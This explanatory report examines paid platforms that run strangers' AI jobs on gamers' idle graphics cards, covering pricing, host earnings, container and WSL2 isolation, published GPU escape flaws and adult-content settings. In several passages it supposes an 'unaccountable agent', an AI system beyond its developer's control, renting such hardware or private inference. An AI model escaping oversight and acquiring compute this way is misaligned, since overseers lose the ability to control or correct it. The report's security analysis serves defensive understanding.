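# Apps that pay gamers to run AI jobs for unknown customers

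## What these services are and who pays whom

Several companies pay people for idle time on their gaming PCs' graphics cards and sell that time to customers, who often use it to run artificial intelligence (AI) models. Salad, a Utah company founded in 2018, is one of the established providers and publishes detailed documentation.

If someone installs Salad's Windows app and leaves their gaming PC on overnight, the app requests work from Salad's servers once the machine is idle. The work may come from Civitai, a website where people generate pictures by typing a description, in which case the PC's graphics card makes pictures for Civitai's users. Civitai pays Salad, and Salad credits the PC's owner with "Salad Balance", which the owner can exchange for games, gift cards or a PayPal transfer. In a testimonial on Salad's homepage, *The orchestration cloud*, Civitai's founder gives the volume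 as 10 million images a day on more than 600 cards, or about one image every five seconds per card. Salad handles "a portion of image generation depending on the time of day", according to a Civitai spokesperson quoted in PC Gamer's *An AI company has been generating porn with gamers' idle GPU time*.

The person with the PC is the host (Salad calls hosts "chefs"), Civitai is the buyer, and Salad is the platform, which matches hosts with buyers and handles payments. A job is any software the buyer runs on the host's machine.

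Most of these jobs are inference, which means running an AI model that someone has already trained. Training a large model takes thousands of graphics cards working in sync, and they must be close together because the delay between distant machines would stall them, according to *El 'Airbnb' de la inferencia* (2026), a report by the Spanish news agency Europa Press. Inference with a small model can run on one card in a home computer. Some jobs do involve training. Each month, Civitai also uses Salad to train more than 15,000 LoRAs, which are small add-ons that teach an existing image model a new subject or style.

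Household cards can run only models whose files the buyer has. In practice these are mostly open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, unlike OpenAI's strongest models, which stay on servers that OpenAI controls. A model is essentially a long list of numbers, and for good speed the whole list should fit in the card's own memory, called VRAM. Eight billion numbers at two bytes each take 16 gigabytes (GB). Thirty-four billion take 17 GB if the buyer compresses each to half a byte, which reduces quality somewhat. The best gaming card on Salad's list, Nvidia's RTX 5090, has 32 GB. Salad's *SCE Architectural Overview*, a guide for buyers, accordingly recommends language models of 7 to 9 billion numbers, or compressed ones of 13 to 34 billion, along with image generators and speech recognition.

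A buyer submits a job to Salad as a container, which is a program packaged with everything it needs that runs separately from the rest of the host's computer. The buyer also chooses how many copies, or replicas, to run, and each goes to a different PC. One short command can request 40 replicas. Replicas stop without warning when the power fails or a host wants to play a game, and Salad then starts a replacement on another machine.

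An AI agent is a model connected to tools that let it carry out a long task by itself, for example by writing and running programs, visiting websites and opening accounts. Most agents have a person or company that set the task, pays the bills and can be held accountable for the results. An unaccountable agent is an AI system that acts on its own with no identifiable person or organisation responsible for it. Its developer may have lost control of it, or the person who started it may be hiding or have abandoned it. Such an agent would still need hardware to run on, so it matters who is allowed to rent a stranger's graphics card, and for what.

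### From mining to AI jobs

Salad began by using hosts' graphics cards to mine cryptocurrency on whichever blockchain paid best at the time, and it gave hosts their share in store credit. By the time it announced a move into other kinds of computing, it had enrolled more than 250,000 gamers, according to TechRadar's *PC gamers invited to build the world's largest supercomputer*. Nearly 10,000 of them were active on a given day, and hosts had earned $500,000 in rewards over the previous three months, according to the press release reproduced in TechPowerUp's *Salad Invites Gamers To Build World's Largest Supercomputer*.

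Much of the money in mining with graphics cards came from Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency. Ethereum used to run on proof of work, in which computers raced to solve a calculation with no other use and the winner earned new coins. In September 2022 it changed to proof of stake, which selects participants by the coins they have deposited, so graphics cards immediately stopped earning its coins. Trend Hunter's *Salad.com Turned 400 Million Idle Gaming PCs Into an AI Cloud* (2026), a short article written with AI assistance and based on Forbes, presents Salad's turn to AI as a response to that loss. This is probably only part of the explanation. In the press release, Salad had already promised hosts jobs in medical research, engineering and AI while their cards were still mining, so Ethereum's change seems to have sped up an existing plan.

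In its guide for hosts, *Getting container jobs*, Salad describes container jobs as its best-paying work but does not guarantee them. When a machine has no container job, the app falls back on mining cryptocurrency, or on selling the use of the household's internet connection, if the host has opted in.

Published figures for the size of Salad's network differ widely. In November 2026, Salad's homepage advertised more than 16,000 daily active graphics cards in over 190 countries. Trend Hunter had reported more than 60,000 in February, and Tom's Hardware's *Startups want to rent your idle gaming PC for AI tasks* repeated 60,000 in September, attributing it to Salad's own listing. An undated sales page still on Salad's website gives 11,000. The network may have shrunk, or Salad may have changed how it counts cards; no public information shows which. The 16,000 figure is the safest to use because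 it is recent and comes from the company itself, which has little reason to understate its supply. It counts cards active over the course of a day, so fewer may be available at any one moment.

Salad also gives a much larger number, 450,000. On its homepage, it defines this as every card that has contributed since 2018, but on the old sales page it calls them "worldwide earning nodes", which could be mistaken for the network's current size. The country figures differ in a similar way. Salad counted hosts in 156 countries in a 30-day sample, but advertises 190 or more. Both could be true if the larger number includes countries where hosts appear only occasionally.

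### The kinds of service

On Salad, a managed platform, the buyer chooses a type of card and a number of replicas, and Salad picks the PCs. Other services divide these choices differently. The last column of the table matters most for judging a service, because a buyer allowed to run any software can do far more with a card than one allowed only to send prompts to a model the platform chose.

| Kind of service | Example | Who picks the machine | What the buyer may run |
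|---|---|---|---|
| Managed platform | Salad | The platform | Any software that fits in a container; Salad also sells prompts to listed models |
| Open marketplace | Vast.ai | The buyer, from hosts' listings | Any software |
| Platform with its own list of models | FAR AI, Darkbloom | The platform | Prompts to the listed models |
| Inference platform with unclear terms | Evolving Edge | The platform | Small open models; published accounts leave open whether buyers can bring their own software |
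| Token-based network | ASI:Cloud | Varies | Varies; on ASI:Cloud, rented cards or prompts to hosted models |

Salad offers both kinds of service, so any judgement about it has to specify the product. Its Container Engine runs whatever program the buyer has packaged, within some rules, while its AI Gateway accepts only prompts, which open-weight models on the network answer.

On Vast.ai, buyers browse individual machines, and the price depends on the host's reliability, the connection and the processor that comes with the card. One listing in TechRadar's *You can now rent a $3000 Nvidia RTX 5090 GPU* paired a gaming card with a server processor and 451 GB of memory, so a Vast.ai host is not always a gamer. The unsigned blog post *cloud gpu rental passive income 2026* states most plainly that renters there run arbitrary code. It is a weak source, but the claim fits the way the marketplace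 works.

FAR AI comes from FAR Labs, an Abu Dhabi company that wants to be the "Uber or Airbnb" of inference. *FAR Labs opens access to cheaper AI inference platform* (Lagonsin, 2026) reported that buyers choose among several models and send their prompts through a single interface. Hosts can't choose which model they run. FAR Labs' software assigns the work and can split a model that is too large for one card across several machines. FAR Labs also mentions support for proprietary models, so some buyers may eventually be able to bring their own, though that would still be more restrictive than letting them run any program.

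Evolving Edge, in Austin, Texas, is further along and has a public beta. It distributes jobs with Ray, an open-source tool that ordinary data centres use for the same purpose, and presents itself as a "social" alternative to them. Its chief executive, John Federico, told reporters that the network could lose 100 of 250,000 machines and keep running. He was making a point about resilience, and the remark doesn't show that the network has 250,000 machines.

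Darkbloom, a service from Eigen Labs, applies the same idea to idle Apple computers. Darkbloom's *The compute grid powered by people* shows a fixed list of a few open-weight models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, each with a price per million tokens (a token is a piece of text, somewhat shorter than a word).

Token-based networks are compute markets that run partly on blockchain software, use cryptocurrency for payment, and may have no single company controlling every job. They are harder to classify because the label describes how they handle money and control, not what buyers can do. ASI:Cloud, described in CUDOS's *aimo network joins asi accelerator*, lets buyers rent graphics cards or call open models that it hosts. CUDOS does not say that any of those cards are in people's homes. Salad has begun a partnership with Golem, an older token-based network, to find out whether blockchain payments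 would cut the fees for paying hosts abroad. Some projects in this area do no useful work. A preprint cited by Europa Press found the equivalent of 320,000 graphics cards doing useless calculations on Pearl, a network that promised to turn mining into AI computation.

A fixed list of models limits what can happen on the host's PC, but an agent running elsewhere could still send prompts to FAR AI or Salad's AI Gateway and act on the answers. In that case the platform knows which model is running and handles every request, whereas the buyer decides what goes in a container.

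### What the buyer pays

Buyers use these services because they are cheaper. Salad advertises rates up to 90% below those of the large cloud companies, and one customer, Blend, says it runs three times the volume at half the cost of the data-centre cards it rented before. The drawbacks are slow uploads and machines that suddenly go offline.

Salad's cheapest card costs $0.015 an hour to rent. In November 2025, TechRadar found the RTX 5090 at $0.25 an hour on Salad, against about $0.32 on Vast.ai. An older, undated press release from Salad lists $0.18 for an RTX 4090 and $0.10 for an RTX 3090, the top gaming cards of the previous two generations. All of these are starting prices. Salad offers four levels of priority and charges more for higher priority. Trend Hunter gives a figure of roughly $0.99 an hour, several times higher than any of these, without specifying the card or priority level.

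Salad bills buyers by the second and only while the container is running, so they don't pay for the time it takes to download the container to the host's PC. A container can be as large as 35 GB compressed. At 20 megabits per second, the slowest connection Salad accepts from hosts, downloading one that size would take nearly four hours, and the PC would draw power the whole time.

Platforms with a fixed list charge by the token instead. FAR Labs listed Qwen3-30B-A3B, a Chinese open-weight model, at $0.03 per million tokens in June 2026, against $0.27 at DeepInfra, a conventional provider. Salad's AI Gateway starts at $0.06 per million input tokens.

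### What the host receives and spends

There is much less information about pay than about prices. Salad's public guides don't list a current rate per card. The app used to show an earnings estimate, which, according to Salad's *How Estimated Earnings Work*, assumed that the current job would continue for 24 hours. Container jobs start and stop, and their pay varies, so the estimate could be far off, and Salad advised hosts to look at their earnings history instead. Salad later announced on its host blog that it was "temporarily" hiding the estimate.

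The rewards in the old press release, $500,000 over three months for nearly 10,000 daily users, come to roughly $17 a month per user. This gives a sense of scale, but it is a poor guide to what AI jobs pay now, because the rewards were for mining and many of those users may have run the app for only a few hours a day.

The host's main cost is electricity. Suppose a PC draws 0.35 kilowatts (kW), the power Nvidia specifies for an RTX 3090 alone, and works 20 hours a day for 30 days. Over those 600 hours it uses 210 kilowatt-hours (kWh), which costs $35.70 at $0.17 per kWh. There are no published earnings to compare with this cost, but the buyer's price can serve as a ceiling on earnings, since a platform cannot keep paying hosts more than it collects. The table repeats the calculation for two newer cards, using Nvidia's specified power and Salad's lowest published prices.

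| Card | Power | Electricity for 600 hours | Buyer pays for 600 hours, at the lowest price | Share the host needs to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 | 0.35 kW | $35.70 | $60 | 60% |
| RTX 4090 | 0.45 kW | $45.90 | $108 | 43% |
| RTX 5090 | 0.575 kW | $58.65 | $150 | 39% |

Hosts can therefore make a profit, but not much with an older card. A host with an RTX 3090 who pays more than about $0.29 per kWh, as many Europeans do, would lose money at the lowest price even if Salad passed on all of it. At $0.015 an hour, a host would normally lose money even with electricity at $0.17 per kWh, because that covers only 88 watts, less than a gaming PC normally uses under load.

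These results would be better with higher-priority jobs, which pay more. A card often draws less power than its specified maximum, but the rest of the PC adds to the total, and if the machine would otherwise be off overnight, its owner pays for all the electricity it uses. The assumption of 20 hours of paid work is the most likely to be wrong. Salad tells hosts that even a top card gets few container jobs when buyers don't want it, and suggests pausing the app when there is no demand. The calculations leave out wear and the price of the card, so they apply only to people who already own one.

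The more optimistic published estimates are doubtful. According to the unsigned blog post, an RTX 4090 on Vast.ai nets $200 to $300 a month. But a faster RTX 5090 would bring in $230 before electricity if it were rented around the clock for 30 days at the starting price of $0.32 an hour. Some hosts surely charge more than the minimum, but $300 is probably too high for a typical owner.

FAR Labs promises hosts a "233% ROI on electricity cost", and Europa Press reported that the company estimated their income at $4.41 a month. These figures are hard to reconcile. If profit is 2.33 times the electricity bill, an income of $4.41 implies a bill of $1.32, which at the prices above would run a 0.35 kW machine for 22 hours. That running time is plausible for a day but strangely low for a month, so either FAR Labs has a lightly used PC in mind or someone wrote "month" instead of "day". The same return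 on the $35.70 bill would mean an income of about $119 a month.

FAR Labs pays hosts by tokens processed, in bank transfers or in USDT, a cryptocurrency pegged to the dollar, so its price list can be used to check what they could earn. At $0.03 per million tokens, a host would have to process about 1.2 billion tokens a month to cover $35.70, even if FAR Labs kept nothing for itself. Over 600 hours, that is 550 tokens every second. A good card can manage this with a small model if it serves many people at once, but only if there are enough buyers. Eigen Labs' *Cost-Efficient Private AI Inference on Verified Macs* offers Darkbloom's hosts all of the inference revenue during the public trial. This is a way to recruit hosts, and it gives little indication of what they will earn once the company takes a share.

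Tom's Hardware ran a headline on 2 September 2026 that profitability "remains unproven". According to Europa Press, the magazine objected that the costs and response times promised by FAR Labs and Evolving Edge are untested until the platforms operate at scale. HotHardware's *Get Paid To Run AI* had said developers could expect full access to FAR AI from the second quarter of 2026, but the service was still in closed testing at the end of June, and in mid-September its launch was still some weeks away. Salad has operated for years and has paying customers, which shows that there are buyers for this kind of service. Salad could use its payment records to show whether the typical host makes a profit after paying for electricity, but it has not published them.

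## Following a job onto the household PC

A buyer starts a job on Salad by naming a container image (the stored file that a container starts from) and the registry (the online library) that holds it. Docker Hub is the best-known registry. The buyer can submit the job on Salad's website or through software that sends Salad the same request.

Salad copies the image into its own private registry. According to *Container Registries*, Salad's guide for buyers, the company keeps the buyer's login for the original registry only until it has made the copy, and it rejects images larger than 35 GB. Hosts' PCs download from Salad's copy, so Salad holds everything the buyer initially submitted.

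Salad then looks for idle PCs with the hardware the buyer asked for. Buyers who pay for higher priority get machines first, and Salad also uses a private "trust rating" to predict how well each machine will perform. Every PC it picks receives a single-use access token, and other hosts cannot download the image.

Container jobs are Linux programs, but hosts have Windows. The Salad app therefore uses Windows Subsystem for Linux 2 (WSL2), a Microsoft feature that runs Linux inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Salad's *What is WSL?*, a guide for hosts, calls this Linux system Salad Enterprise Linux. Salad's software decrypts the image only when the container is ready to start. Salad then passes in the buyer's settings, which can include passwords for other services, without storing them on the PC.

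A running job can use the graphics card, a share of the processor and memory, and up to 250 GB of temporary disk space. Salad blocks access to extra devices and does not allow privileged mode, which would give a container most of the powers of the Linux system around it. Jobs cannot use Docker to start more containers inside their own. A job can make outgoing connections, but nobody on the internet can connect to it unless the buyer switches on Salad's gateway.

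A job can change after it starts. Buyers can open a terminal in a running container and type commands, and the job can download more programs or model files. Salad's copy of the image therefore records how the job began, but may not reflect what it did later.

When the job stops, Salad removes the image and the job's data from the PC. If a replacement starts on another machine, it gets an empty disk. However, according to Salad's November 2024 guide to registries, PCs can keep encrypted pieces of an image, called layers, to make later starts faster. Layers from a public registry can stay for up to 30 days. For a private registry, the limit is five minutes, or 30 days as an option. Salad may have changed these periods since, but in October 2026 it still mentioned caching images to speed up downloads. Salad therefore most likely deletes the working copy at once and leaves some encrypted layers.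 The host then has part of a stranger's software on disk for a while, in a form that cannot run by itself. The job's own files are gone, so the host has little to examine if they later suspect that something went wrong.

### Which side each measure protects

A job might try to read the host's personal files or take over the PC, and a host might copy the buyer's private model or read customers' data. Salad lists its security measures together, although most of them protect only the host or only the buyer.

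| Measure | Does it protect the host from the job? | Does it protect the job from the host? |
|---|---|---|
| WSL2 virtual machine | Yes; this is the main barrier | Only weakly, because Windows controls the virtual machine |
| No privileged mode or extra devices | Yes | No |
| Incoming connections off by default | Partly; outsiders cannot connect to the job and use it as a way into the home | Partly; outsiders cannot connect to it |
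| Encryption and one-time tokens | No | Yes, until the job starts |
| Falco intrusion detector | Possibly, depending on Salad's rules | Yes; this is the use Salad describes |
| Bans on hosts | No | Yes, as a deterrent |
| Deletion afterwards | Partly; it removes leftover programs | Yes |

Encryption is the easiest of these to misread. Every image arrives encrypted with AES-256, a strong and widely used method, which keeps the host from reading it. A host may find this reassuring, but a harmful program does the same harm once Salad's software has decrypted it.

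Falco could work in both directions. KubeDojo's *Module 4.3* explains that this open-source monitor hooks into the kernel, the core of the Linux system, and watches system calls. These are the requests programs make to the kernel to open a file, start another program or use the network. Whoever runs Falco writes the rules for what raises an alarm. Examples in mhdomer's tutorial *Week 2 — Day 13* include a cryptocurrency miner starting up and a connection to an unusual address, both of which could be signs of abuse by a buyer.

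Salad, however, describes Falco as a defence against hosts. It mentioned Falco in an older FAQ for buyers, when explaining what happens if a host tries to get into a container. At the time, Salad checked for actions such as opening a folder or a shell (a window for typing commands). If it found one, it destroyed the Linux environment and blacklisted the machine. It planned to add Falco for "a more robust set of checks". The current guide lists Falco just before "chef banning", and its security measures include no matching penalty for buyers.

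So Falco on Salad mainly detects tampering by hosts. Salad may also have rules against abusive jobs, but it has not published them. Such rules would be harder to write than rules against hosts, because a shell inside a container is suspicious if the host opened it, but buyers are allowed to open one. Similarly, a job that contacts hundreds of websites may be doing what its buyer is paying for.

### How well a container and WSL2 hold a job

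A container has its own files and its own view of which programs are running, but it shares the kernel with everything else on the same Linux system. gVisor's developers, who make a tool for isolating containers more strongly, point out that the usual restrictions limit the requests a program can make to the kernel, but the program still interacts with that shared kernel. A flaw in how the kernel handles one request can be enough for a program to escape the container.

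On Salad, the kernel at risk is the virtual machine's, not Windows's. A job that broke out of its container would still be inside Salad Enterprise Linux and would have to get through another barrier to reach the host's files. This is a much better design than a container alone. Researchers at the cloud security company Wiz, who have found several container escapes, recommend adding at least one strong barrier such as virtualisation.

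WSL2 is less isolated than most virtual machines, though, because Microsoft made it for people who want to use Linux and Windows together. By default, a program in WSL2 can open Windows files and start Windows programs. The WSL security guide for Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux, rates such a system as secure as "any arbitrary program" running on the same Windows account. Even full administrator rights inside Linux give a program only the Windows user's ordinary permissions, but on a typical home PC those cover the user's documents, photos and browser data.

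The owner of a WSL system can turn these connections off. Microsoft's *Advanced settings configuration in WSL* lists separate settings for attaching Windows drives, for networking and for starting Windows programs. Salad tells hosts that a job "cannot see your files". Whatever the settings, this should be true of a job that stays in its container, but if a job escapes, it depends on whether Salad has changed the defaults. Salad supplies its own WSL configuration and asks hosts not to edit it by hand, but its guides do not describe these settings. Hosts who open a shell in Salad's Linux system to check them risk having their machine banned. Salad could settle the question by publishing the configuration.

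WSL2 has bugs of its own. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-57968*, an entry in a database of security flaws, describes one that let a user who already had access gain higher privileges. The entry does not describe an escape from Linux into Windows, and OffSeq had found no reports of attacks using the bug by late November 2026. Microsoft fixed it in version 2.7.8, but it is still a good reason for hosts to keep WSL up to date. They can check their version by typing "wsl --version" in PowerShell, the Windows command tool.

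Antivirus software gives hosts little additional protection. Some products flag the Salad app because it uses WSL and, on machines with mining enabled, mining software that malware also uses. Salad calls these warnings false positives and shows hosts how to allow the app. Salad may well be right about its own app, but that doesn't show whether the next buyer's container is safe.

Gamers may notice a smaller problem sooner than any attack. WSL2 needs the PC's virtualisation features, and Salad's *Container Workloads and Your PC*, an older post for hosts, warned that in rare cases the anti-cheat software in games such as Valorant may not start while those features are on.

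### Why the graphics card adds risk

An AI job needs the graphics card, which gives it a path from the virtual machine to the PC's real hardware. In WSL2, the job's requests reach the card's driver in Windows, the software that controls the card. Part of that driver runs with far more access to the system than an ordinary app has. Graphics drivers are also large and accept complicated instructions, so they are likely to contain mistakes. A job that used only the processor would not need to use this code.

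The graphics card's memory can also be a weakness. Memory chips store data as small electric charges in tightly packed rows. A program that rapidly and repeatedly reads the same rows can disturb the rows beside them and change data it has no permission to modify. Researchers call this Rowhammer and have known about it in ordinary computer memory for years.

In *GPUBreach* (2026), a University of Toronto team used Rowhammer to alter the tables that control which parts of a card's memory each program may use. They could then read and change any of the card's memory, and from there they took control of the rest of the computer. The attack worked even with an active IOMMU, a hardware filter that is supposed to limit which parts of the PC's main memory a card can reach.

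Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) covers two related attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge, which fail if that filter is on. GeForge changed 1,171 bits on an RTX 3060, an ordinary gaming card. Consumer cards had no fix when HackingPassion, a personal security blog, wrote about the attacks.

These experiments don't show that a Salad job could take over a host's PC. The Toronto team demonstrated its full attack on an RTX A6000, a workstation card, and gained control of a Linux system. WSL2 puts Windows between the job and the tables that the attackers altered, and nobody in these accounts reports an attack that got through that layer. The layer may make this kind of attack harder without ruling it out, because a virtual machine cannot repair a fault in a memory chip. The type of memory also matters, since the attacks were on GDDR6 and cards in the RTX 3080 and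 3090 class use GDDR6X.

Error-correcting memory (ECC) is a partial defence because it repairs isolated changed bits. Most gaming cards don't offer it. For Nvidia cards that do, Salad has a guide showing hosts how to turn it off so that jobs can use all of the VRAM. This makes no difference to most hosts, but Salad's advice here favours the job's performance over a protection for the PC.

### Known escapes from GPU containers

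The best-documented escape involves the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, free software that many cloud companies use to connect containers to Nvidia cards. Researchers at Wiz found that a malicious container could exploit the toolkit's setup process, which runs with high privileges, to gain full control of the machine it runs on. They reported the flaw to Nvidia at a hacking contest in Berlin on 17 May 2025. Nvidia published its security notice on 15 July, and Wiz published *NVIDIAScape* two days later. Versions up to 1.17.7 had the flaw and version 1.17.8 fixed it.

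Nvidia rated the flaw's severity 9.0 out of 10. The US cybersecurity agency CISA noted no known attacks at the time, according to MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025), the flaw's entry in the main public catalogue.

The effect on WSL2 is less clear. Nvidia's description in the catalogue covers "all platforms" and lists Linux, Windows and macOS, but it doesn't name WSL2. People do use the toolkit inside WSL2, so the flaw probably affected those with an old version. Salad has said it runs containers with containerd, a common open-source program, but not whether it uses Nvidia's toolkit to connect them to the card. If it did, an attacker who exploited the flaw would have gained control of Salad Enterprise Linux, but would still have needed the file-sharing links described above or another flaw to reach Windows.

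The people at risk also differ. Wiz's main worry in data centres was for other customers whose data and models were on the same machine. On a household PC, the host is the most exposed. The next buyer could also be at risk if an escaped job left something behind in the Linux system. In an older post for hosts, Salad promises to destroy the computing environment after every job, which should protect the next buyer if "environment" means the whole Linux system and not only the container.

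Wiz had already disclosed a similar flaw in the same toolkit in 2024. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* describes another serious one, from 2026, that affected versions up to 1.19.0 and could let an attacker run code and gain higher privileges. Version 1.19.1 fixed it. After three serious flaws in about two years, there may well be more. How quickly Salad updates the software on thousands of PCs therefore matters as much to a host as whether any particular flaw affected it, and Salad publishes no figures for this.

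### Other devices in the home

A job can cause trouble on the home network without breaking out of any sandbox. If it can make an ordinary connection to the router's settings page, a printer or a network drive, it can try to use them.

Salad's *Networking / Container Gateway* tells buyers that a job can make "any outbound requests" over the host's connection, and mentions no exception for addresses inside the home. According to Microsoft, WSL2 uses network address translation by default, so Linux gets a private address and Windows forwards Linux's traffic as if it were Windows's own. The Linux system can normally connect to other devices, though they have difficulty connecting to it.

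Salad may use a firewall to stop jobs from reaching other devices on the home network. This would be sensible and not difficult, because home networks use a few well-known address ranges that a firewall can block. Until Salad confirms that it does this, hosts should assume that a job can reach other devices. They can limit the danger by connecting the PC to the router's guest network, which most routers keep separate from the main one, and by setting strong passwords on the router and any network drive.

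### What Salad's record covers

In its July 2026 guide for buyers, Salad reports "no known leaks or compromised workloads to date". That is a good sign for a company that runs jobs on computers it doesn't control. But "workloads" are the buyers' jobs, so the statement, read literally, covers only hosts who stole from jobs or tampered with them. It doesn't cover jobs that attacked a host's PC or home network, or buyers who used the machines to harm somebody else, though Salad may have had no such cases either.

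The word "known" also limits the statement, because Salad can count only what it detects. The owner of a Windows PC has a lot of control over a Linux system running inside it. CyberArk's *Running Sensitive Apps in WSL* found that an ordinary Windows program, without administrator rights, can read and change all the files in a WSL system. Salad's encryption and intrusion checks are meant to make this harder. Salad would probably catch a casual host but might miss a skilled one, since Falco works inside Linux while Windows controls the disk and memory underneath.

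Salad also cites its compliance with SOC 2, a standard for which outside auditors examine how a company protects customers' data. The older questions and answers specify Type 1, which assesses the design of a company's controls on a single date, rather than Type 2, which tests whether the controls worked over a period of months. The July 2026 guide doesn't specify the type. Either type of audit mostly covers Salad's duties to its customers, so it is weak evidence that hosts are safe.

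On its support site, Salad answers "No" when asked whether users can access the content of a model running on their machine, and refers to the measures it takes. Elsewhere it classes medical data covered by HIPAA, the US health privacy law, as unsuitable for its network. The HIPAA restriction is the more realistic guide to how much a buyer should trust a stranger's PC.

### Vast.ai and hardware-encrypted services

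On Vast.ai, each buyer's software runs in an unprivileged Docker container with its own files, processes and network. Its *Security FAQ* doesn't mention a virtual machine around the container. Without one, a job that escaped the container would directly reach the machine's main operating system, so the container matters more to a Vast.ai host than to a Salad host.

Vast.ai is more open with buyers about the opposite risk, the one hosts pose to them. It tells buyers that providers' security "varies significantly" and that individual hosts may have less formal measures, and it advises them not to store passwords on rented machines. Buyers who want more security can limit their search to data centres that Vast.ai has vetted.

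Prompt-only platforms such as FAR AI pose the least risk to hosts, because an attacker would have to find a flaw in the platform's own program before reaching any of the barriers described here.

None of these arrangements stops a determined host from looking at a job. Cohere's *Security Model* says that whoever supplies the machine "can read anything in host memory" unless the hardware prevents it. Some data-centre processors and graphics cards do prevent it by running the job in a trusted execution environment, which keeps the job's data encrypted or otherwise inaccessible to the machine's owner, even while the job is running. The hardware also produces a signed report of what software has started, which a buyer can check before sending anything private.

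Chutes, a company that sells AI inference on a token-based network called Bittensor, offers some of its models this way, using Intel's version of the technology for the processor and Nvidia's for the card. The company says in its *Terms of Service* that it designed these models so that hardware suppliers cannot read what customers send, but admits that flaws in processors and their built-in software can break the protection.

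Gaming PCs mostly can't do this because both the processor and the graphics card have to support it. Intel and AMD put the necessary features in server processors, and Nvidia puts them in data-centre cards and a few professional ones, but not in its GeForce gaming cards. The Vast.ai machine with a server processor and an RTX 5090 would have met at most half of the requirement. Salad could encrypt more of what it stores on a host's disk, but it can't add the missing features to the host's chips.

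This technology would not make hosts any safer from jobs, and they would know less about what was running. If a customer of Chutes also turns on end-to-end encryption, the company cannot read the messages it passes along either. An unaccountable agent using such a service would have the same privacy from the machine's owner and the platform as any other customer.

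## Finding out what the host is told

Salad hosts agree to AI jobs in advance. The app starts container jobs automatically, and Salad's guide for hosts doesn't describe any step where they can see what a job is for and accept or refuse it.

Salad lets hosts decide which resources to share and when, and they can turn off whole types of work, such as mining. They have much less say over who uses their graphics card and for what. The only such choice in Salad's guides is whether to allow jobs that may produce adult content.

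Hosts also accept a contract. Salad's *Terms & Conditions* page has separate terms for hosts, last updated on 28 September 2026, and for buyers, updated a day later. Both hosts and buyers must acknowledge that they have read their terms before they start. A contract can settle who is responsible if something goes wrong, but a host accepts it before the first job arrives, so it can't describe the buyers whose jobs come later.

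### What a Salad host can learn about a job

In this table, "no" means that Salad's guides for hosts describe no way to find out.

| Information | Before the job | During the job | After the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of job | The host chooses which types to allow | The load on the PC gives a rough idea | Partly; bandwidth-sharing pay appears in the earnings history |
| Buyer's name | No | No | No |
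| AI model | No | No | No |
| Prompts | No | No, and trying to look can lead to a ban | No |
| Output | Only whether adult content is allowed | No, and trying to look can lead to a ban | No; Salad deletes it |
| Websites contacted | No | Only by monitoring the home network | Sometimes, if a website blocks the household |
| Pay | Demand for the card, but no fixed rate | Not reliably | Yes |

Hosts can learn little about what a job does from the load it puts on their PC. According to Salad, container jobs and mining both use the graphics card fully, so a noisy fan could mean either. Jobs that need only the processor can be light enough to run while the host plays a game. Salad has a help page for hosts who see no Salad activity in Task Manager, the Windows tool that lists running programs.

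Hosts can find out more about money than about the jobs they run. Salad's Network Monitor shows which graphics cards are in demand, and hosts can set an alert for when demand for their card rises. Salad credits pay for container jobs immediately, so hosts can see how much their machine earned without knowing what the job was.

A host may not learn which websites a job contacted until one of them stops working. In an older post on container jobs, Salad warned that some jobs collect public data from the web, which websites may mistake for bot activity and block the household for several days.

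In the same post, Salad assured hosts that "a real company" was behind every container job. Hosts have to take this on trust because they don't learn the company's name. Salad's homepage has customer testimonials, but hosts can't tell from them whose job they are running.

### How Vast.ai and fixed-model services compare

Vast.ai hosts could learn more by inspecting the jobs on their machines. A computer's administrator can normally list the programs running in a plain Docker container like Vast.ai's, open its files and see its network connections. This would often reveal the model, and also the prompts if the job saved them unencrypted.

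However, a host who opens those files is snooping on a customer, and most hosts wouldn't know how to open them. Vast.ai's listings help buyers compare machines but don't describe the buyers to hosts. The listings also show the hourly price, so a Vast.ai host knows more about pay before a job starts than a Salad host does.

Darkbloom's hosts know in advance that each job will run inference on one of the listed models. Eigen Labs presents the service as private, so hosts shouldn't expect to read the prompts or answers. FAR Labs pays by the token, so its hosts could estimate from their earnings how much text they had processed.

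A host on either service still wouldn't know what the answers were for. The same model could be summarising a school essay or directing an agent on another computer.

### The adult-content setting

On 18 April 2024, the technology news site 404 Media published *Gamers Are Renting Their Idle GPUs to Generate AI Porn* by Emanuel Maiberg. The full text is also on a gaming magazine's forum under the title *Idle GPUs Are the Devil's Workshop*. Maiberg signed up as a host and found that Salad opted his computer in to adult jobs by default. To opt out, he had to choose to configure job types manually, then untick the box that appeared. PC Gamer's writer repeated the test and agreed that the option was easy to miss.

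Moderators on Salad's Discord server, where hosts chat and ask for help, said instead that the box was unticked by default. The two writers' tests are better evidence of the default for new hosts in April 2024. The moderators may have been thinking of an earlier version of the app, or a settings page that existing hosts saw.

Civitai was already a buyer, and the heads of the two companies had been discussing the work publicly on LinkedIn since October 2023. In March 2024, Salad's chief executive, Bob Miles, announced that Salad was providing just over a million hours of graphics-card time a month, equal to about 1,400 cards running day and night. Civitai's founder replied that he was happy to be "a big part of this".

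404 Media was interested in Civitai because of what some of its users wanted to make. Its earlier investigation, *Inside the AI Porn Marketplace Where Everything and Everyone Is for Sale*, found sexual images of people who had not consented to them, made with models that users shared on Civitai. In December 2023, 404 Media reported that OctoML, another company that ran Civitai's image generation, thought it had produced images that "could be categorized as child pornography". OctoML then stopped working with Civitai. By April 2024, Civitai had some protections against sexual images of celebrities, but Maiberg found them easy to get around until 8 April. The weakness disappeared after he asked the company about it.

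There is less evidence about Salad's own machines. Salad acknowledges on its website that some customers run jobs that produce adult material, so hosts' cards have almost certainly made pornography. PC Gamer thought it "highly likely" that they had made it for Civitai. But Maiberg found no evidence that Salad's machines had made sexual images of real people without their consent. He reported only that this was possible, because Civitai was a customer and its protections had been weak. Salad and Civitai both declined to say how many images were involved, so outsiders could not estimate how likely it was.

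Salad acknowledged Maiberg's request for comment but didn't answer his specific questions. He asked several times why it classed all image generation as adult. Salad's failure to answer fits poorly with its commitment to hosts of "maximum transparency" about its business practices, which came with an invitation to ask questions. A host with the same question could have asked the moderators, but their account of the default conflicted with what new hosts found.

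### What the setting does now

In September 2025, Salad's *Workload Preferences* page told hosts that they could change the setting at any time in the app. Salad also promised to ask them to opt in or out when they first installed the app or updated to the latest version. This would be an improvement if hosts had to make an active choice, but Salad's description would also fit a screen with the box already ticked. The app's guides still listed a page on adult job preferences in December 2026.

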